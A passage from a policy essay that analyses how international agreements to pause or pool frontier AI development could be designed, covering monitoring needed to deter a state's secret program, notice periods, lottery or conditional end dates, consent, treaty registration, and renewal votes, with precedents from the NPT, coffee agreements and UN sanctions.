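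The loss of 100 assumes that the rival is prepared to resume development. If neither member is prepared, both need two years to resume and neither falls behind. A member that prepares alone gains a two-year head start. If that head start is worth more than about 63, each member does better by preparing, whatever the other does, so both spend 60 and neither gets ahead. This is another prisoner's dilemma, over preparation instead of training runs. If the head start is worth less, both can stay unprepared, as long as each is confident that the other is unprepared too.

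### When a lead is too large to punish

The threat to resume development deters a breach only if the other members can resume before the defector's lead becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how long they have.

Two countries pause frontier development, with one six months behind the other. Their capabilities stay frozen, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower starts a secret program later in the pause, it starts with the same knowledge but more computing power, so it catches up faster. In Gan's example, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheats from the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. (The first figure is longer than the six-month gap because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's methods, and has less left to copy as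 it closes in.)

The leader has to discover the program and restart within that time. Gan supposes that monitoring turns up evidence at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the leader has w months to respond, it catches the follower in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires

m ≥ ξ/w

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how tempting a successful breakaway is compared with cooperation. It is 0.383 in the example. On the first day of the pause, one finding every 31 months on average is enough, because even a 32 percent chance of being caught in time makes cheating not worthwhile. As w shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, and eventually it costs them more than they gain from cooperating. That happens when the leader has less than 6.9 months to respond, which is 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month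 31.8. If it costs twice as much, cooperation cannot start. A two-month delay between discovering the breach and restarting brings the limit forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. The time to respond can run out even if a visible lead stays the same, so a ten-year agreement that lets its members' computing power grow without limits could become harder to enforce every year.

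The problem is worse when the two countries are nearly equal. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Deterring the follower then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for in Gan's main example. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the gap in Gan's example is realistic, although China's access to computing power is a separate question.

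With the minimum monitoring needed to deter a rational follower, a follower that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. Under Gan's formula, reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is three and a half times the maximum that both countries would accept. Governments that worry about a reckless or mistaken rival might therefore find the minimum far too low.

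The injured country may also not carry out its threat if it thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe. It may prefer to stay paused even after it discovers the cheating. Gan reruns the game assuming an immediate race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the risk enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4.

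In Gan's model, a known end date limits what a late cheater can gain. The pause is due to end after 36 months, and a follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 cannot catch up before the leader resumes, though it may narrow the gap. So if a member needs months to turn a breach into a lead, as navies needed years to build a battleship, a breach just before the end may gain it little. Gan doesn't model a random end date, but one would probably remove this protection. At a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, the agreement has only about a 2.5 percent chance of ending in any six months, so a cheater could nearly always count on having enough time.

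Under an exclusive arrangement, unlike a pause, a member that breaks away has to catch up with a joint project that keeps advancing. This helps a great deal in Gan's main example, where a leader can stay ahead of the follower indefinitely by spending just under 1 percent of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But that follower is weak, since its own research would be only 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability. A country that hosted half of the joint project's computing power and employed many of its engineers would be a much stronger rival.

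Two other recent models help separate the end date from the size of the lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) ranks agreements by how much defecting first raises a member's chance of winning the race, and treats the one with the smallest increase as the most stable. Preparation raises that chance, so an agreement that limits preparation may hold better than one that only hides its end date. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the uncertainty is about how capable a system must be to count as superintelligence. A confident frontrunner might race if it knew this threshold, but uncertainty means that neither country can be sure of winning. This uncertainty may deter defection better than an uncertain end date, because a member can stay ready for a sudden end but cannot know from its readiness alone whether its lead will be enough.

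### How much notice to give

Suppose the agreement continues for a two-year notice period after officials draw the black ball. Members that need two years to get ready can wait for the announcement, and each spends 6 on preparation instead of an expected 60.

The drawback, as with any countdown, is that both members may defect as soon as they hear the announcement. The damage depends on L. If neither member has prepared and the notice period is no longer than L, neither can have a frontier program running before the agreement ends. The battleship treaties worked much like this after Japan gave notice. If the notice period is longer than L, a member can start preparing on the day of the announcement and begin racing before the other can lawfully respond.

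The ideal notice period would be just long enough for members to prepare, but some need more time than others. A state with large data centers and experienced engineers might need a few months, while one with neither might need years. A notice period long enough for the slower state gives the faster one time to build a lead. A member that has secretly prepared also has a reason to defect on the day of the announcement, before the others catch up, although a sudden end would give it the same head start.

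Notice shorter than L can still make standing readiness unnecessary. Suppose a member loses 50 for each year it remains unready after the agreement ends, which matches the earlier loss of 100 for two years. At a hazard rate of 5 percent, it will risk being unready for up to 1.2 years rather than pay 3 a year to stay ready, because 0.05 × 50 × 1.2 = 3. The notice period therefore only has to cover the rest of the time it needs:

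| Time needed to get ready | Shortest notice that makes standing readiness unnecessary |
|---|---|
| 4 months | none |
| 1 year | none |
| 2 years | about 10 months |
| 5 years | about 3 years 10 months |

Notice helps members a lot when they need years to get ready, and they can do little harm before it runs out. It helps much less when they can get ready quickly, and it gives them time to break away. But if each year of being behind meant a loss of 200 instead of 50, even members that needed only a year would want about eight months' notice. Governments that expected a short lead in AI to be decisive might put the loss at least that high.

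Finke recommends four months' notice, for a different reason. The proposal concerns a single member's withdrawal. Finke imagines a member withdrawing because a country outside the agreement is about to catch up, having just obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and started to build a site for them. The fastest a frontier data center has been built so far is about four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A member that had to give much more than four months' notice might fall behind before it was free to respond.

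Finke's figure is a maximum set by how fast an outsider can build, while the readiness calculation gives a minimum set by how fast members can build. The two are compatible if members already have suitable data centers. If a member had to build a gigawatt site from scratch and took 12 months from the date of notice, it would not be ready until eight months after a four-month notice period ended. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power, and that construction does not get faster. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

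Four months is fairly short for a treaty notice period. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analyzed in *Exit, No Exit*. Among arms control treaties, New START and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice, the original START treaty six, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons twelve. Under the last of these, a departing state remains bound after its notice period ends for as long as it is a party to an armed conflict.

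Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, collected the notice periods in 619 environmental agreements:

| Notice period | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| less than 12 months | just over 25% |
| exactly 12 months | about 34% |
| more than 12 months | about 2% |
| none stated | about 36% |

Twelve months' notice is also the default under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties when a treaty implies a right to withdraw without setting terms. But Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, note that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample depart from that default.

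These differences are probably not just habit. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), a chapter on treaty design, argues that details such as notice periods keep states from using exit rights opportunistically. Peacock and colleagues report that the study of 86 agreements found longer notice periods where members had more reason to defect. By that pattern, an exclusive AI arrangement should have an unusually long notice period, but Finke's argument about construction speed favors a short one. Peacock and colleagues also found that states were more likely to sign environmental agreements with notice periods of over a year, though only about a dozen agreements had them. States were more likely to sign if they had accepted similar clauses before, so governments might find 12 months easier to accept than a figure calculated from construction times.

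### What inspectors could change

Inspectors may do most to discourage preparation by showing members that nobody else is ready, which gives them less reason to prepare themselves. This works even if the treaty allows preparation. If the treaty forbids it, inspectors can also make it more expensive. In the readiness calculation, a 20 percent annual chance of being caught and fined 10 adds 2 to the yearly cost of 3. The total of 5 equals the value of readiness at a hazard rate of 5 percent, so a slightly larger fine would deter it.

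Inspectors would have to work faster as the agreement aged. In Gan's main example, discovering a secret program after ten months is soon enough if the program began on the first day of the pause, but too late if it began a year later. Slower growth in computing power would give inspectors more time. Cooperation in the example can last until month 18.9 if computing power doubles every six months, but only until month 10.9 if it doubles every three. A treaty that limited how many chips each member could add would make response time shrink more slowly, and the chip tracking proposed by Scher and colleagues would help enforce such a limit.

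Notice could also help inspectors. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, points out that a state that announces its withdrawal opens itself to scrutiny, unlike one that secretly breaks the rules. Drafters could make the announcement trigger daily access to data centers and a full count of chips until the agreement ends. They would have to write this into the treaty at the start, because a member that wanted to leave would be unlikely to agree to it later.

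Inspectors can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use far more easily than they can find out what engineers know. Scher and colleagues would check the research restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, but a government could still keep a small team working on designs it never tested at scale. If the team cost 0.5 a year and halved the loss from being caught unready, saving 50, it would be worthwhile at any hazard rate above 1 percent. Members would therefore probably keep such a team under almost any lottery negotiators might choose.

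## What an uncertain ending costs member states

Members that never intend to defect still must plan for when they may resume national development, and must tell their parliaments how long they have given it up for. An uncertain end date makes both harder, so the agreement may lose some of the members it needs.

### Planning without a date

Under a fixed ten-year term, a student can start a five-year doctorate halfway through and graduate just as national laboratories reopen. Under a lottery with a 10 percent chance of ending the restrictions each year, there is a 59 percent chance that they will still apply when a student who starts today graduates, and a 35 percent chance that they will still apply in ten years. A ministry planning power stations for data centers and a company planning a chip factory face the same odds. If they build early, they may pay for capacity that nobody can use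 for frontier training, but if they wait, foreign competitors may be ready first.

A national program to train frontier models, unlike power stations and chips, has no other use until the arrangement ends, and its staff would be hard to replace. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their draft would restrict. The joint project could employ some of them. The rest would have to decide whether to wait or change fields, and a small country could lose most of its specialists either way.

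The joint project needs long-term commitments too. Suppose a member needs six years of profits to recover its investment. A fixed ten-year term leaves four years to spare, but a lottery with the same expected lifetime gives the member a 41 percent chance of losing money. Forethought suggests that governments could promise to buy very large numbers of chips at a future date, to reduce uncertainty for Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Suppliers would give that promise less weight if the buyer might have no use for the chips next year. The treaty could keep purchase contracts in force after the arrangement ends, but that would shift the risk from suppliers to taxpayers.

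Members might respond to an uncertain ending by pooling less. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* likewise finds, in its model, that the best degree of cooperation is lower when a country may leave an agreement.

### Who bears the uncertainty

The United States has the most money at stake because it has the largest AI industry, but it would also be well protected. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A contracted company would stay at the frontier during the arrangement and could resume its own development soon after it ended, an advantage its domestic competitors would not have.

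Countries with smaller but ambitious AI industries would probably suffer most. They have companies and specialists to lose, and staying ready for a sudden end would take a larger share of their budgets than of a major AI power's, since a frontier data center costs roughly the same whichever country builds it. A country with no AI industry would have little AI development to resume, and its main risk is losing its share of the profits, or its access to the project's systems, at short notice.

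These countries could not easily insure one another, because insurance works well when losses come at different times and the agreement would end for every member on the same day. The states closest to the frontier, which might gain from an early end, could promise to compensate the others. If a small member would lose 20 from an end within the first five years, a full guarantee would be worth about 8 to it on the day of signature. But after an early end, the small member would have to collect from a state that had just become free to race ahead, so it should ask for the money in advance.

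An uncertain end date affects which states join. Koremenos (2005) found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that states use limited terms more when they face more uncertainty and when they are more averse to risk. Members that cannot insure themselves should therefore care most about a limit, but a lottery limits only the average length of the agreement. If the agreement has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, it has a 12 percent chance of lasting more than twenty years.

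### Limited terms as a way to share uncertainty

Limited terms are common. In the random sample that Koremenos describes in *The Continent of International Law*, over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental agreements have them. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a short term often makes a commitment credible, because governments can keep a bargain for a few years even if they could not promise to keep it forever.

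The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised prices by giving each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African exporters expected to grow and wanted room to do so. A limited term settled the argument, since each side could accept the quotas for a while and then negotiate new ones. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 agreement. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined without a time limit. The United States disliked cartels, but it feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbors during the Cold War.

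*Loosening the Ties that Bind*, an earlier paper by Koremenos, models the same idea. In the model, the parties don't know at first how an agreement will divide the gains, but they learn from experience. The less they know at the start, the more they want a limited term and a chance to renegotiate. Limited terms may also speed up the first negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without a limited term took twice as long to negotiate, presumably because governments bargain harder over an agreement that may bind them indefinitely.

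Members of an exclusive arrangement would be unusually uncertain about their gains, because a share in the joint project could turn out to be worth more than a member's whole economy or very little. A limited term would help, but the limited terms Koremenos describes end on known dates. If a lottery set the end date, the arrangement might end before the members had learned anything, or leave them with the original shares for decades.

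Drafters could reduce this problem by separating the date for renegotiation from the date exclusivity ends. Members might reopen the shares and votes every five years, while a lottery decided when exclusivity ended. If the old terms continued whenever talks failed, the date for talks would not be a possible last day, and backward induction could not start there. But a member that likes the old terms can stall, as with Intelsat. A default less favorable to that member might help, such as equal votes for all founding members until they agree on something else, though the United States might refuse to sign on that basis.

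### Consenting to an unknown date

The main objection to a concealed end date is that a state that signs the treaty has not properly consented to it. On this view, a state can consent only to what it knows, and the end date is one of the treaty's main terms.

The first premise is more plausible if it means only that a government should know what it has promised to do. Requiring the government to know the consequences as well would be too strong, since no coffee exporter knew in 1962 what its quota would earn.

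The end date is a main term of an agreement because it determines how much a member promises. In the running example, a member gives up 2 a year through restraint, so it gives up 10 under a five-year agreement and 40 under a twenty-year one. Governments have treated duration as important. In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco describes how the first American draft of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no time limit, and how European governments objected. A German official worried that his country's industry would fall behind modern technology. Switzerland could hardly imagine an open-ended commitment in a field that was developing so fast and unpredictably. Italy's representative warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset". The negotiators settled on 25 years, and Tanzania complained that even this would leave developing countries technologically backward for a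 quarter of a century.

Publishing a range of possible end dates could answer part of the objection. If the members knew that the concealed date fell between year 8 and year 12, they would know they were giving up between 16 and 24. But they would also know the latest possible date.

States can consent to a known procedure with an unknown result, as they do whenever they submit a dispute to binding arbitration. A lottery fits this description well because its odds are public, every member is equally ignorant of the result, and each can check the draw.

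The reply is less helpful for a sealed date. If the custodian picks the date at random by published rules, the procedure is much like a lottery drawn early. If lawyers choose it for undisclosed reasons, the members have consented to a judgment they cannot examine. If only some members know the date, they have bargained with an unfair advantage. Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may claim that its consent is invalid if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud. A member that knows the date but claims not to might be committing fraud, whereas members that agree to keep it secret from everyone are not.

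Even when a lottery decides when a treaty ends, the treaty can bind people who never consented to it. If it has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, it has a 4 percent chance of lasting more than thirty years, long enough to bind governments whose members were children when it began.

### Registration, ratification and the right to leave

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty with the UN Secretariat as soon as possible, and the Secretariat to publish it. The rule comes from a provision in the League of Nations Covenant, which followed a public reaction against the secret treaties of the First World War. Under the Covenant, an unregistered treaty was not binding. The Charter imposes a milder penalty, which is that the parties cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

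A lottery clause is easy to register, since its odds are in the text. A sealed date is harder. The members could register the treaty with the date's cryptographic fingerprint, then register the date itself on the day the custodian reveals it. Lawyers might disagree about whether that was "as soon as possible". Until then, the public could not learn from the fingerprint how long the treaty was due to last, though a rule against secret terms is meant to make such information public.

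Legislatures pose a harder problem. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. The British government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can block ratification. Legislators who don't know the end date can't estimate the cost of what they are approving, but if the government tells them, the date probably won't stay secret for long. An American president could avoid the Senate vote with an executive agreement, but Congress would still have to fund the joint project and would want to know for how many years. If a lottery determines the end date, legislators can at least debate the odds.

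The Vienna Convention would allow any of the three kinds of uncertain ending, because Article 54 lets a treaty end under its own provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent. A member that wants to leave on its own has fewer options. Article 56 rules out withdrawal from a treaty with no provision on ending or leaving, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A treaty that ends by lottery or on a condition does have such a provision, so a member could not easily rely even on those exceptions. Without a withdrawal clause, it would have to wait for the lottery or condition to end the treaty, or persuade all the other parties to consent.

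Article 62 offers a narrow way out when circumstances change fundamentally. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke finds it hard to say in advance what would qualify, but suggests that one likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Members of a treaty about fast-moving technology might struggle to argue that they had not foreseen this. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use this rule to leave a treaty on Danube dams, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

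### When the condition never comes

A condition for ending the arrangement can be entirely public, so parliaments can debate it and members can register it. That makes consent less of a problem at the start. The difficulty comes later, because whoever certifies that the condition has been met can decide how long the others remain bound.

The UN sanctions on Iraq had an uncertain end date. The Security Council imposed them after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and set vague terms for lifting them. According to MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995), this gave each of the five permanent members a "reverse veto". The sanctions had to stay unless all five agreed that Iraq had met the council's objectives, which each member could define for itself. The council lifted the main sanctions in 2003, after an invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

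Precise conditions can fail too. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, describes a 1999 resolution under which certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the UN secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden to a country that had indicted him. The Taliban never did, and his death made the condition impossible to meet. A 1995 resolution worked better. It set earlier sanctions to end a fixed time after the secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords, which they did the following month. Unlike signing a document, solving the problem of controlling advanced AI isn't something that named parties can do in public on a given day, so an exclusive arrangement's condition would probably be closer to the Iraqi one.

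Galbraith argues that when the Security Council lets someone else end a resolution, there must be protection against arbitrary use of that power. This protection can come from the choice of who holds the power or from the standard they must apply. An exclusive arrangement also needs protection against an arbitrary refusal to end it, because the joint project's managers and the states that control them might prefer to keep their monopoly. Finke notes that a condition requiring a particular state's participation gives that state considerable influence over whether the agreement stays in force.

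Members may not be able to tell whether the arrangement will end late or never. Suppose they think there is a one in five chance that nobody can ever meet the condition for ending it, and that otherwise the condition has a 10 percent chance of being met each year. If the arrangement is still in force after ten years, the chance that it will never end has risen to 42 percent. After twenty years it is 67 percent, and the chance of the arrangement ending in the following year has fallen from 8 percent to about 3. Members then have more future cooperation to lose by defecting, so the growing likelihood that the monopoly is permanent makes restraint easier to sustain.

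The monopoly could also become permanent in practice, even though it is legally temporary. After fifteen years without a national program, most members would have few engineers who had ever trained a frontier model outside the joint project. Only one or two states might be able to run their own program when the restrictions ended. Scher and colleagues concede that their own agreement, which also centralizes AI infrastructure and tracks researchers, would create some authoritarian risks, although they expect greater ones without it. A government would find such powers easier to keep if nobody knew when it had to give them up.

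### A fixed date as a check

A fixed date limits this power because no one has to certify anything. Whoever wants the monopoly to continue must persuade the other members, and may have to offer them something. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year mark worked this way. Many non-aligned countries were dissatisfied with the nuclear powers' progress on disarmament, and Onderco lists three alternatives to making the treaty permanent: a conditional extension, rolling extensions with a "green light", where members would have to vote to continue after each period, and rolling extensions with a "red light", where the treaty would continue unless they voted to stop. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, but the nuclear powers had to accept commitments in return, including a promise to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996.

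Since then, members have had periodic reviews but no vote on whether the treaty continues. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without consensus, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *No Outcome, No Excuse* attributes the treaty's loss of credibility partly to an imbalance between the demands on countries without nuclear weapons and the slow pace of disarmament. The treaty is still in force, so permanence may have served its main purpose. But members of an exclusive arrangement should not expect a review to restrain the joint project if a failed review has no consequences.

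A vote to continue is a stronger check. The Security Council now renews many sanctions this way, and Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* suggests that the United States and its allies may have to compromise on the texts to get the nine votes they need. In an exclusive arrangement, frequent votes would give weaker members more control, but every vote would also be a possible last day. In the final year before a vote, members will restrain themselves only if they think renewal is likely enough:

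| Time between votes | Chance of renewal needed if defection pays 3 | Chance of renewal needed if defection pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 90% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% |
| 5 years | 29% | 64% |
| 10 years | 17% | 47% |

If the temptation to defect is strong, annual votes would work only if renewal were almost certain, and then they would hardly be a check. A vote every five years looks like a more reasonable compromise. Finke warns that a scheduled renewal also gives outside interests a set time to influence governments, and AI companies would surely use it.

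The treaty should also specify what happens if the members do not decide. Before 1995, some developing countries claimed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would expire automatically at the end of its first term. Graham disputed this reading in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*.

Relaxing the limit on national training runs in steps could curb the joint project's monopoly without making everything depend on one vote. For example, the limit could rise every three years unless two thirds of the members voted to hold it. The joint project could not then preserve its whole monopoly by withholding a single certificate, and members would regain some practice at building advanced systems before the final step. However, the limit might rise while the systems it allowed were still dangerous, because too few members voted to hold it.
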